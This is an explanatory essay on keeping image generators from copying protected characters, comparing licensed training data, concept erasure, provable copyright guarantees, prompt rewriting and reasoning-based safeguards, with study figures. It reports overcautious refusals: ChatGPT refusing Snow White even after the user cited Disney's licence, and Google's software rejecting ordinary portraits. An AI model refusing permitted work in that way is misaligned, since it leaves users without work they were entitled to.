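- The German publisher Carlsen has sued OpenAI over a picture-book unicorn called the NEINhorn. It alleges that even the simplest prompts make ChatGPT produce illustrations almost indistinguishable from the originals, according to International Publishers Association's *German publisher Carlsen files lawsuit against OpenAI*.
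- Axel Scheffler, who illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*, said he was "seriously considering" legal action after seeing AI pictures of its monster, as TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies* reported in November 2026.
- In October 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab found ChatGPT producing pictures suspiciously similar to published New Yorker cartoons, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026).

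Carlsen's claim is still an allegation, and none of these cases shows how often safeguards fail. But they suggest that the safeguards around ChatGPT, which had been blocking requests for Mickey Mouse since early 2024, were not reliably protecting less famous work almost three years later.

The same layers can also block too much. In December 2025, just after Disney announced it was licensing characters to OpenAI, a writer asked ChatGPT for an image of Snow White. According to MediaPost's *Snow White and the Seven Prompts*, ChatGPT refused, and kept refusing after the writer pointed out the licence. The filters apparently still applied a rule that predated the licence.

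Other refusals have no obvious connection to anyone's rights. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer complained that since 15 July 2026 Google's software had been rejecting ordinary commercial portraits as possible policy violations. It accepted a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background but rejected one of a smiling woman holding a notebook. The customer could not find out which rule the software was applying, and one complaint does not show how common such mistakes are.

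## Whether protected works can be kept out of a model

If a model had never learned what Mario looks like, a generator would need no filter to keep him out of a picture of a plumber. Some developers try to achieve this by training only on pictures they have permission to use. Others remove a subject from a model they have already trained. Researchers have also looked for training methods that put a mathematical limit on how much any one work can affect the output.

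### Licensed training pictures

Adobe launched its Firefly image generator in March 2023 and said it had trained the model on pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. Getty Images, which sells stock photographs, released a generator later that year and said it had used only its own creative library. Both companies promise to cover some customers' costs if someone sues over a generated picture.

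An indemnity determines who pays for a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop a model from generating Mario. It is also weak evidence that the model was trained only on licensed pictures, since OpenAI offers an indemnity and doesn't limit itself to such pictures. Cohen notes in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that OpenAI's terms in June 2025 excluded from its indemnity any output that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products. A game studio would normally do at least one of these with a generated picture.

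A licence covers only the rights of whoever grants it, which may not include everything visible in the picture. A photographer who licenses a street scene with someone dressed as Mario doesn't own any rights in Mario, and neither does a fan artist who licenses a drawing of him. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Goldsmith had authorised one illustration, but Warhol made 16 works. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on the photograph could still produce images that infringe Goldsmith's copyright, even if the portraits were lawful.

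Protected works can also enter a model through pictures made by other generators. In April 2024 Adobe acknowledged that about 5% of Firefly's training pictures came from other AI tools, including Midjourney, because people had submitted them to Adobe's stock library. Adobe said moderators check every submission for recognisable characters and logos. That should catch most pictures of Mario, but moderators are less likely to recognise a minor character.

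Experience with nudity suggests that filtering a training set only partly keeps unwanted material out of a model. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and retrained the model, which took about 150,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared the old and new models on 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures. The number of pictures with exposed body parts fell only by about half, from 796 to 417. Copyrighted characters may be even harder to filter out, because the software has to recognize each one.

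Independent figures for licensed models are scarce. The best evidence that permission to use the training images isn't enough to keep protected characters out is still the model trained on Creative Commons photographs, which drew Spider-Man when a prompt named him. Since April 2025, Adobe's Firefly app has offered models from OpenAI and Google alongside its own, so customers also need to check which model they are using.

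A developer could get a much firmer guarantee by training only on pictures made before the protected work existed. A model trained on pictures from before 1981, when Mario first appeared, could not have learned what he looks like, but it would also have learned little about what video games look like. An ordinary licensed model is a compromise. It probably draws Mario less often for the studio, because fewer of its training pictures connect him with plumbers, but nobody can promise that it never will.

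### How concept erasure works

Developers can also try to remove Mario after training. Concept erasure means altering a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject or style. Gandikota and colleagues published an influential method that needs only the subject's name and no pictures of it. To erase Mario, it would work as follows:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One stays fixed, and the other is the copy to be edited.
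2. The editable copy starts generating a picture from the prompt "Mario" and stops partway, while there is still noise in it.
3. The fixed copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it.
4. Software combines the two predictions into a target, and adjusts the editable copy so that its own prediction for "Mario" moves closer to that target.

The target is

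*prediction without prompt − strength × (prediction with "Mario" − prediction without prompt)*

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the editable copy learns to steer images away from Mario when his name is in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the adjustment 1,000 times for each subject, which takes far less computation than training a new model.

In the ideal case, the edited model draws each picture with a probability proportional to

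*original probability ÷ (how likely the picture is to be labelled "Mario")^strength*

Suppose a model can draw only two plumbers, Mario and one that nobody owns, and draws each half the time without a prompt. The chance of fitting the label "Mario" is 90% for a picture of Mario and 1% for a picture of the other plumber. At strength 1, each plumber's score is his original share divided by that chance. Mario's score is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the other plumber's is 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50, so Mario's share of the pictures falls from 50% to about 1%. Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly.

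The result also depends on which parts of the model the developer changes. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the layers that connect the prompt's words to the picture, the model stopped imitating Van Gogh for prompts that named him and kept most other styles intact. Changing the remaining layers removed aspects of his style everywhere, including from pictures in other artists' styles. The studio's request for a video-game plumber doesn't contain Mario's name, so a developer would probably have to change the remaining layers and accept the damage to other pictures.

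Other methods train the model to treat the unwanted name as a harmless replacement, called an anchor. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) describes one of these, Unified Concept Editing, which calculates the new weights directly instead of adjusting them gradually. The developer supplies one list of subjects to redirect and another of subjects to leave alone. The obvious anchor for Mario, "video game plumber", may not work well because an unedited model already connects those words with him.

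*Erase but Preserve* (2026) computes an anchor for animation characters instead of picking a phrase. It also lets the user control how much of a character to remove and can handle several characters at once. It makes the replacement while the model generates the picture, acting on the parts of the prompt that relate to the chosen character, so somebody still has to choose the character first.

### What else disappears

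Gandikota and colleagues tested their method on ten kinds of object. For each one, they edited a separate copy of Stable Diffusion and generated 500 pictures of every object. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested object in these pictures.

| Erased object | That object, before | That object, after | Other nine, before | Other nine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
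| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

French horns disappeared almost completely, but the model also lost much of its ability to draw things like golf balls and parachutes. Churches mostly survived. Increasing the strength removes more of the target but does more damage. In tests on nudity, strength 1 removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while strength 10 removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

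Incomplete erasure often removed an object's distinctive features and left the rest. Churches, for example, lost their crosses. This might be enough for a protected character, since a plumber without Mario's cap, moustache and proportions is roughly what the studio wanted. But none of the ten objects was a character, so the experiment doesn't show whether erasure would remove the features that matter in copyright.

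Newer evaluations are less encouraging. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods, including the one by Gandikota and colleagues, with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects of different sizes, colours and materials. The unedited model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure, objects that should have been removed still appeared in 23% to 35% of tests, depending on the method and the software that judged the pictures. Accuracy on objects that should have stayed fell to between 53% and 68%.

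A method that erases the target more reliably can also damage more of the other objects a model draws. Unified Concept Editing kept about two-thirds of the other objects but left the target in nearly 30% of tests. RECE, a stricter variant, left the target in about 23% but kept only about 58% to 60% of the others. Subjects similar to the erased one were damaged most, so erasing "red car" could spoil a red bus. This is a problem for the studio because the subjects most similar to Mario are other cartoon plumbers, which it needs the model to draw well.

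Erasure also affected details unrelated to the target. After Saha and colleagues erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. They found that the model misplaced colours, sizes and materials in this way more often after erasure than before.

These tests used older versions of Stable Diffusion. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, note that most erasure research was designed for such models, while newer ones like FLUX are built differently. They found that the few existing adaptations for newer models either erased unreliably or removed too much. Their method pulls the model towards a harmless anchor while pushing it away from the unwanted subject. In its most favourable comparison, the model retained about 75% of the other celebrities, compared with about 17% under the previous best method. It still lost about a quarter of the celebrities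 it was meant to keep.

Gandikota and colleagues described their erasure as permanent, but researchers have often recovered erased subjects. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a subject and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. A customer who hears only that a company has "removed" Mario can't tell which kind of method it used.

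### Works that nobody listed

A developer can list subjects to erase from a model, including Mario and any other character a large studio reports, but most protected works will never be on that list. Copyright begins as soon as someone draws or photographs something, without registration, so no complete list of protected works exists. A little-known wildlife photographer has the same kind of right as Nintendo but no famous name for a developer to add.

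Erasing a broad category from a model doesn't reliably remove its members. In six categories that Saha and colleagues tested, erasing the general term left its members in place more than 80% of the time. For example, a model could still draw cars after "vehicle" was erased. Similarly, erasing "Nintendo characters" might leave Mario largely untouched. Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing the members of a category one at a time, but this requires the developer to list them.

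Each new model is trained on newer pictures, so the developer has to repeat the work and add recent characters to the list. *Guardians of Generation* (Roy, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) objects that erasure takes a lot of computation and is poorly suited to fine-grained copyright protection. Its alternative rewrites risky prompts without changing the model, but it also checks them against a predefined set of protected concepts.

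Developers would have to take some entries off the list as copyrights expire. Even while a copyright lasts, erasing a character from a model removes it for everyone, including Nintendo's own staff and anyone drawing a lawful parody. Developers can make exceptions for particular customers more easily with a filter than with an edited model.

In the plumber example, erasing Mario from the model could still be quite useful. He would be near the top of any list of characters to erase, and the studio loses nothing if the model can't draw him. The developer could reasonably promise fewer images of Mario, though not zero, and would have to check that the model can still draw a convincing plumber.

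### A limit on the influence of one work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee that doesn't depend on naming each work. They call it near access-freeness. For every protected work, they compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without that work. The real model meets the standard if, for every prompt and every possible output,

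*probability under the real model ≤ 2^k × probability under the safe model*

The number k sets how strict the guarantee is. At k = 0, no output can be more likely than under the safe model, while at k = 6, an output can be at most 2^6, or 64, times as likely. Suppose the safe model would produce a close match to the otter photograph by coincidence with probability 2^-20, about one in a million. At k = 6, the real model would produce one with probability at most 2^-14, about one in 16,000. At k = 20, the limit would be 1, so the guarantee would not protect the photograph.

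Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues proposed a method that needs only two models. The developer splits the training pictures into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, software takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales up the results so that they add up to 100%. An output that only one model has memorised gets a very low probability, because the other model almost never produces it.

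The table applies this rule to three invented cases. In each case, the subject's row leaves out only ordinary pictures that both models can draw.

| Subject | Model A | Model B | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter photograph, only in A's half | 50% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Mario, with pictures in both halves | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Mario, with every picture in A's half | 75% | about 0% | about 0% |

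Vyas and colleagues tested a related method on a collection of tiny pictures, after adding many copies of two images to it. The full model, trained without protection, reproduced both. Their method generated a picture, compared its probability under the full model and the two half-models, and tried again if the gap was too large. None of 2,000 pictures from the protected model copied either image, and the method rejected only about 3.5% of the full model's output.

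The k in that experiment was about 500, a much weaker guarantee than the 6 in the earlier example. Vyas and colleagues reply that generating any particular picture exactly is extremely unlikely anyway. They put the probability for a typical picture in this collection at around 2^-7,680, so even multiplying it by 2^501 leaves an exact copy practically impossible. But this calculation covers only exact copies. A recognisable Mario can take an enormous number of forms, which together are far more likely than any single picture.

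### Thousands of other Marios

The middle row of the table shows the main difficulty. If a developer removes one picture of Mario, the model still learns to draw him from thousands of others. The "safe" model then draws him about as often as the real one does, so the real model meets the standard even though it still gives the studio pictures of Mario.

Vyas and colleagues anticipated this, and say that few or none of the pictures left in may share protected content with the one taken out. If a work appears in several pictures, they suggest splitting the data into one more part than there are pictures of the work, so that at least one part lacks it. That is manageable for a photograph with three copies, but 5,000 pictures of Mario would require training 5,001 models, each on a small fragment of the data.

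Their more practical suggestion is to group related pictures and keep each group together. If every picture of Mario went into the same half, the combined model would almost never draw him, as in the last row of the table. The developer would not need to erase anything, and the same split could protect many characters at once. Software could find most of these pictures from their captions, and a few it missed might not be enough for the other model to learn to draw him. Less famous characters would be harder to group, since their names may not appear in the captions.

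### Objections from copyright law

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind are too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through copies and adaptations, as in the Warhol example. They argue that the guarantees are also too strict, because they restrict borrowing that copyright allows, such as taking ideas or making a parody. The US Supreme Court, for example, sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" that borrowed substantially from the original.

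A more permissive safe model doesn't easily fix this. Suppose a developer lets the safe model for Mario learn enough about him to draw parodies. The real model must also stay close to the safe models for all the other protected works. If those were trained without Mario, they almost never draw a parody of him, so the real model can only rarely draw one too.

Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, but says this objection attacks a straw man. He wants conditions that are enough to prevent infringement, even if they also block some lawful pictures, because rules that are too strict can be improved later, while rules that are too lenient fail to prevent infringement. The studio would probably agree, because it doesn't need parodies of Mario, even lawful ones.

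Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann make a more basic legal objection that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen quotes this objection and accepts it. Near access-freeness may make similar pictures rarer, but the guarantee is not much help in court if one appears anyway.

### Copying that the guarantee allows

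Cohen also proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce training data exactly. One of his proofs uses a deliberately perverse training method that stores each work under a description of its unprotected ideas. Suppose one half-model always returns the stored photograph for the prompt "otter leaping in the rain", so every other picture has a probability of zero. The other half-model might produce that photograph once in a trillion attempts. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each picture leaves only the photograph, and scaling up then raises its probability to 100%.

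The rule permits this because k in the two-model method can vary by prompt, and here it becomes huge. Fixing k at a small value for all prompts would prevent this failure. But each answer can still reveal a little about the training data, and Cohen shows that a user could in principle reconstruct all of it by asking enough questions.

Nobody would build a generator this way, so the proofs show what the definition fails to rule out rather than what ordinary models do. Cohen also discusses experimental evidence from Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi. When they generated a single picture from the original caption of an existing one, the result copied the existing picture 0.40% of the time. When they generated many pictures and kept the closest, the figure rose to 13.64%. Cohen considers this good evidence of a weakness, but notes that they tested a modified version of the method.

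### The clean-room alternative

Cohen's own proposal takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without access to the original. He calls a user blameless if they would almost never copy a protected work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A good training method should ensure that blameless users rarely copy anything with the real model either.

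A studio that types "video game plumber" is blameless, because a model trained without Mario would almost never produce him from that prompt. The developer should therefore protect the studio. Someone who carefully describes Mario's face, cap and overalls might get something very like him even from that model, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Cohen proved that developers can provide this protection with differential privacy, a training method that adds randomness so that no single item has much effect on the model. The guarantee requires what he calls a golden dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any protected work. The set could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain only one picture of Mario, counting fan art and photographs of costumes.

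Leaving out a small extra term, the limit is roughly

*chance of copying ≤ e^ε × number of protected works × chance of copying in the clean room*

Here e is about 2.718, and ε measures how much one item can affect training. With ε = 5 and 200,000 protected works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could keep the clean-room risk to one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the upper limit on the real risk is about 3%. At one in a million, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical, but he thinks the multiplier is much too pessimistic because most protected works have nothing to do with any given request.

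The data are an even bigger obstacle. Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and building one large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless. A developer could use a small golden dataset to adapt an existing model, but that would not remove Mario if the model had already learned to draw him.

His framework does suggest a simpler indemnity, in which the developer would pay whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could inspect the data to check. Mario would be an easy case, and the studio would not have to prove how it worded its prompt or edited the result.

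Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen relies on the belief that people avoid copying every day, but admits that he has no good explanation for why they can. The experiments on unconscious plagiarism give some reason to doubt this belief, at least for users who spend days refining a picture. A studio that types three words is more likely to be blameless, because it contributes almost nothing that it could have remembered from Mario.

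## Whether a model can judge before it draws

Illustrators keep Mario out of a commission by thinking about the request and drawing a different character, so nobody has to reject the picture afterwards. A generator would come closest to this if it predicted what a request was likely to produce and changed the drawing itself. The simplest attempts replace a few words in the prompt, while the most ambitious have a model reason about the request before the drawing starts.

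### Rewriting the request

Luxi He and colleagues tested two simple methods on their 50 characters: rewriting risky prompts and adding negative prompts. Rewriting made recognisable characters less common and worked best together with negative prompts, but some characters still appeared.

Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), researchers at the reinsurer Munich Re, later measured the two methods separately and together in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. They used the same 50 characters and three models. The table shows how many of the pictures human judges considered copies.

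| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Ten keywords instead of the name | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name, plus a negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Keywords, plus a negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of 50 characters, so one character accounts for two percentage points and small differences mean little. The overall fall, from 33 or more characters to five or fewer, is far too large to be due to chance.

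The rewriting in this test was crude. It replaced Mario's name with "red hat, mustache, blue overalls and white gloves", which is close to a list of what an illustrator would change. The hidden instructions that ChatGPT apparently received for DALL·E 3 required a description of a specific different character. That should work better than only removing the name, because a prompt for a tall woman in a green raincoat, for example, gives the model something to draw in place of Mario.

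Rewriting also depends on detecting the risk. Sarna and colleagues always knew which character to avoid, but the studio's request for a video-game plumber contains no name to replace. Roy and colleagues use two detectors. One compares the prompt numerically with a list of protected subjects and related terms. The other is a language model, such as GPT-4, that checks the prompt against a written policy and can detect indirect references to a subject. A language model then rewrites the prompt, and the software repeats the check until nothing on the list remains.

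The image model finally receives a blend of the original and rewritten prompts. When Roy and colleagues described cartoon characters without naming them, raising the rewritten prompt's share of the blend from 60% to 75% reduced the number of characters that software recognised from 8 to 2. They don't give a matching count for the unprotected model, so it is hard to say how much the method achieved. On one graphics chip, a picture took about 185 to 251 seconds with the method and 36 to 57 without it.

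One of their examples shows how rewriting can go too far. If a policy disallowed pearl earrings, a request for a portrait of a girl wearing them could become one for a young woman with "a unique ornament". Copyright doesn't restrict Vermeer's 17th-century *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, and nobody owns the idea of pearl earrings, so an illustrator would have just drawn them.

### Steering away from a name

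A negative prompt changes the drawing process as well as the words. Ordinary guidance compares the model's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without one. A negative prompt takes the place of the missing one:

*guided prediction = prediction with "Mario" + weight × (prediction with prompt − prediction with "Mario")*

In the ideal case, the probability of drawing a given kind of picture is then proportional to

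*how common that kind is × (fit to the prompt)^weight ÷ (fit to "Mario")^(weight − 1)*

In the model with only two equally common plumbers, the prompt "video game plumber" fits Mario at 0.6 and the other plumber at 0.2, and the label "Mario" fits them at 0.9 and 0.01. With a weight of 3, each plumber's score is his prompt fit cubed divided by his label fit squared. Mario scores 0.216 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.27, and the other plumber scores 0.008 ÷ 0.0001, or 80. Dividing by the label term cuts Mario's share of the pictures from about 96% to about 0.3%.

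Real models follow instructions much less reliably, as the 16% and 44% in the table show. But the comparison is harsh because the request named the same character that the negative prompt was meant to exclude. Some pictures contained only a background, which avoids copying but isn't something a client would pay for. The studio's request doesn't mention Mario, so it conflicts less with the negative prompt.

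Because a negative prompt has to name the characters to exclude, a developer could have a language model guess which ones a request is likely to evoke and list them there. This would probably work for Mario, but it wouldn't help with a character the language model had never encountered.

### Making the picture more generic

Chiba-Okabe and Su proposed a method called genericization in 2025, which Sarna and colleagues describe as producing the most general image. The idea fits copyright law fairly well, because nobody owns the copyright to a stock figure. When Sarna and colleagues combined methods, some of the pictures came out generic. A request for Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, produced an ordinary snowman, and one for Buzz Lightyear produced a generic astronaut with wings.

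If "general" means typical of what a model draws, the most general video-game plumber may well be Mario. The method needs a broader idea of plumbers than the one the model learned from games.

An illustrator also has to deliver more than a generic character. The studio wants a plumber that nobody else owns and that players will remember. A bland man with a wrench avoids the ownership problem, but players won't remember him.

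### Telling the model to be original

Sarna and colleagues also added instructions to their prompts. They named one version after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through a problem step by step. This version told the image model to imagine a novel interpretation, add a creative twist, and finally make sure the picture was legally distinct from the copyrighted one. The other version, a task instruction, asked for an original creation with "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing".

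Diffusion models like these can't carry out such steps, because they never inspect the finished picture to compare it with anything. The supposed reasoning is therefore just more wording, and the results depended heavily on the model:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name, plus step-by-step wording | 38% | 80% | 62% |
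| Name, plus task instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |

The task instruction nearly eliminated copies from Stable Diffusion 2 but barely affected the other two models. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, which makes their copying harder to prevent with an instruction. They also had GPT-5 write five versions of the instruction and chose the one that worked best on Stable Diffusion 2, which may explain part of the difference.

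Combined with rewriting and a negative prompt, either instruction reduced the rate to zero for Stable Diffusion 2 and to between 2% and 6% for the other two models. The rate for those two had already been 10%, so each improved by two to four characters.

Pikachu stayed recognisable in new clothes and partly different colours, while a new outfit and an altered face were enough to make Mickey Mouse acceptable to the judges. PixArt kept drawing Groot, the tree-like Marvel character, under all three kinds of prompt that the researchers illustrate. The instruction was to change clothes, colours and shapes whoever the character was, but a good illustrator would first work out what makes that particular character recognisable.

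### Thinking before drawing

Some commercial systems now include a model that reasons before drawing starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, compares two modes of the same product. The instant mode draws straight away, while the thinking mode first reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search. OpenAI also trained the thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of drawing it as asked.

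OpenAI gave both modes 3,112 prompts that it had designed to produce prohibited pictures. The thinking mode produced so few that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough for analysis. An automated grader judged every picture ten times.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited pictures the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
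| Prohibited pictures the filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Before filtering, the thinking mode produced about 70% fewer prohibited pictures for the same number of attempts. This is good evidence that a system can change what it draws in response to a rule. But the results after filtering were almost identical, because the filters caught a smaller share of the thinking mode's prohibited pictures.

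About 0.84% of the thinking mode's attempts ended in an undetected prohibited picture, against 0.87% for the instant mode. If the filters had still caught 96.1% of prohibited pictures, the thinking mode's figure would have been only about 0.26%. The most likely explanation is that the thinking mode dealt with the most obvious requests, which the filters would have caught anyway. The prompt filter's results fit this explanation, since it caught 77.2% of the instant mode's prohibited pictures but only 47.8% of the thinking mode's. Judgement and filtering seem to miss many of the same requests, so combining them gains less than their separate scores suggest.

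Judgement still has advantages that the last row of the table doesn't show. The filters blocked about 21% of the instant mode's pictures but only about 6% of the thinking mode's, so more users of the thinking mode presumably received something they could use. OpenAI doesn't report how closely the altered pictures matched what people had asked for, or how often the thinking mode needlessly altered a request. Judgement would matter more where filters are weak, as they are for little-known works.

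None of this measured copyright. OpenAI gives violence and sexual content as examples of the categories it tested and never mentions protected characters. The result may not carry over to copyright, since a model can learn what violence looks like in general, while avoiding a copy requires information about a particular earlier work. Web search might help the thinking mode check whether a planned character already exists, much as an illustrator consults references. It might also return pictures of Mario and make a copy more likely. A test could show which effect is stronger, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

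### One sentence about creators

A system that reasons about requests needs some idea of which pictures to avoid. OpenAI sets out general principles for its models in a public document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version covers this subject in one sentence, which requires models to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful (OpenAI, 2025). The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it.

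In the first of two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, and the model declines but offers to discuss its themes. In the second, the model refuses to get around a news site's paywall. Neither example involves a picture, and both users ask for an existing work, whereas the studio asks for a new one.

OpenAI acknowledges a related limit elsewhere in the document. The model lacks the information to judge some violations of its usage policies, because they depend on what people do with content afterwards, so OpenAI handles those mainly through the surrounding system. A picture of Mario is partly this kind of problem. Midjourney makes much the same point in its defence, but OpenAI concludes that the company behind the model should take other measures.

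OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that dealt with teenagers and unsupported premises, among other things, but list no change on creators. A larger revision in October organises the document around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is much closer to what a client expects of an illustrator than the rule about lyrics. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

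*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and is testing new training methods. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of a request for lyrics likewise doesn't teach a model what to do when asked to draw a plumber.

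Other developers have written documents of this kind. Microsoft published one in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the one the company uses to train Claude, and stresses that it explains the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Reasons could be useful in the studio's case, because "the client needs something it can publish as its own" covers not only Mario, as "Don't draw Mario" does, but also the otter photograph and characters nobody thought to list. Published experiments on image generators haven't tested whether models trained on reasons copy less.

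### When a rule meets the wrong request

Google's Gemini showed the limits of a written instruction in February 2024. Image generators often draw a narrow range of people when a prompt doesn't specify who they should be. A request for a doctor, for example, might nearly always produce a white man. To counter this, Google gave Gemini a hidden instruction to vary the people it drew. Gemini also applied the instruction to historical scenes, and users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within days.

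Most illustrators would see no conflict here. They might vary the faces in a hospital brochure because the client probably wants its patients to feel included, and they would keep to the historical record in a textbook because the reader wants to know what happened. Both choices follow from the same unstated expectation that a picture should suit its purpose. The instruction described the right drawing for the brochure but didn't include the reason for it.

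Google could have added an exception for history, but it would then have had to decide how to handle a historical musical with a deliberately diverse cast, or a fantasy story set in something like medieval Europe. Each exception would have needed its own exceptions, for the same reason that no contract can list everything a client doesn't want.

A written rule about protected characters could fail in the same way, by blocking lawful pictures of Mario or by missing a copy of him under another name. The episode is nearly three years old, and later models are much better at reading context, so it is better evidence of the weakness of bare instructions than of what systems can do now. OpenAI still defended written instructions in its 2025 Model Spec. It conceded that a model could in theory derive many of its defaults from broad principles, but argued that doing so on the fly was impractical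 and made the model's behaviour harder to predict.

### The illustrator's steps, one at a time

To judge requests as a competent illustrator does, a system would have to recognise risks, ask about them, change the design, decline if necessary and give credit where it is due. Current systems can do parts of each, but unevenly.

Language models recognise famous characters best. One trained on a lot of writing about games can connect "video game plumber" with Mario before the image model draws anything, without a list from a studio's lawyers. Recognition gets weaker as the work gets more obscure, as it does with people. A generator's language model and image model may also have been trained on different material, so the image model could reproduce something that the language model would not recognise.

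A chatbot can easily ask users questions, but OpenAI restricts which ones. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, but its section on illicit behaviour forbids them to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the same approach applies to copyright, a model could ask whether the studio wants a cartoon or a realistic plumber, but it could not decide whether to refuse by asking if the studio holds a licence from Nintendo. This makes some sense, because an illustrator can ask to see the licence, while the system can't check the answer and anyone who wants Mario can claim to have one.

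A system can draw several answers to an ambiguous request, which is impractical for most illustrators. ChatGPT's thinking mode can make multiple pictures from one prompt. It could give the studio three quite different plumbers to choose from, which would resolve most of the ambiguity without any questions.

The rewriting experiments measure how well systems can alter a character's design, and they suggest that systems do this fairly well once they have identified the character. Researchers seem to have done little testing on requests where the system first had to identify the character without a list or a hint from them.

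Declining is the step systems already perform most readily, sometimes too readily. In the Model Spec's lyrics example, the model at least offers the user an alternative. An image generator could similarly decline to draw Mario and offer an original plumber instead. ChatGPT took this approach in early 2024 when asked for Mickey Mouse.

Image generators almost never credit the artists who influenced a picture. OpenAI attaches provenance information and an invisible watermark to its pictures, which help people establish that its software made them but don't identify those artists. A model could name an influence when a user asks for an homage to a particular comic, because the request names it. For most other pictures, nobody can trace the sources reliably enough to give credit.

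### Whether following a policy counts

A system that follows a written policy has arguably not internalised anything. OpenAI wrote the rule about creators and can change it. If a system avoids Mario only because a hidden instruction mentions Nintendo, it will draw him again once somebody deletes the instruction. Google's experience with historical pictures suggests that such a system may also keep following an instruction where its purpose no longer applies. A person who had internalised the norm would notice that something had gone wrong.

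The opposing argument is that people also learn norms from others. Comedians find the rule against stealing jokes in a beginners' guide and can still make it their own. The rule is theirs if they follow it when nobody repeats it. Training can get a model to do the same because it changes the weights, so the developer doesn't have to include the rule in every prompt. OpenAI's thinking mode produced fewer prohibited pictures before filtering, which OpenAI attributes to training. On this view, the source of a norm is irrelevant as long as the system applies it sensibly to cases that the people who wrote it never considered.

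The second answer is more convincing, because people get most of their norms from others too. It also sets a demanding test, which a trained habit might pass but a hidden instruction or a filter does not.

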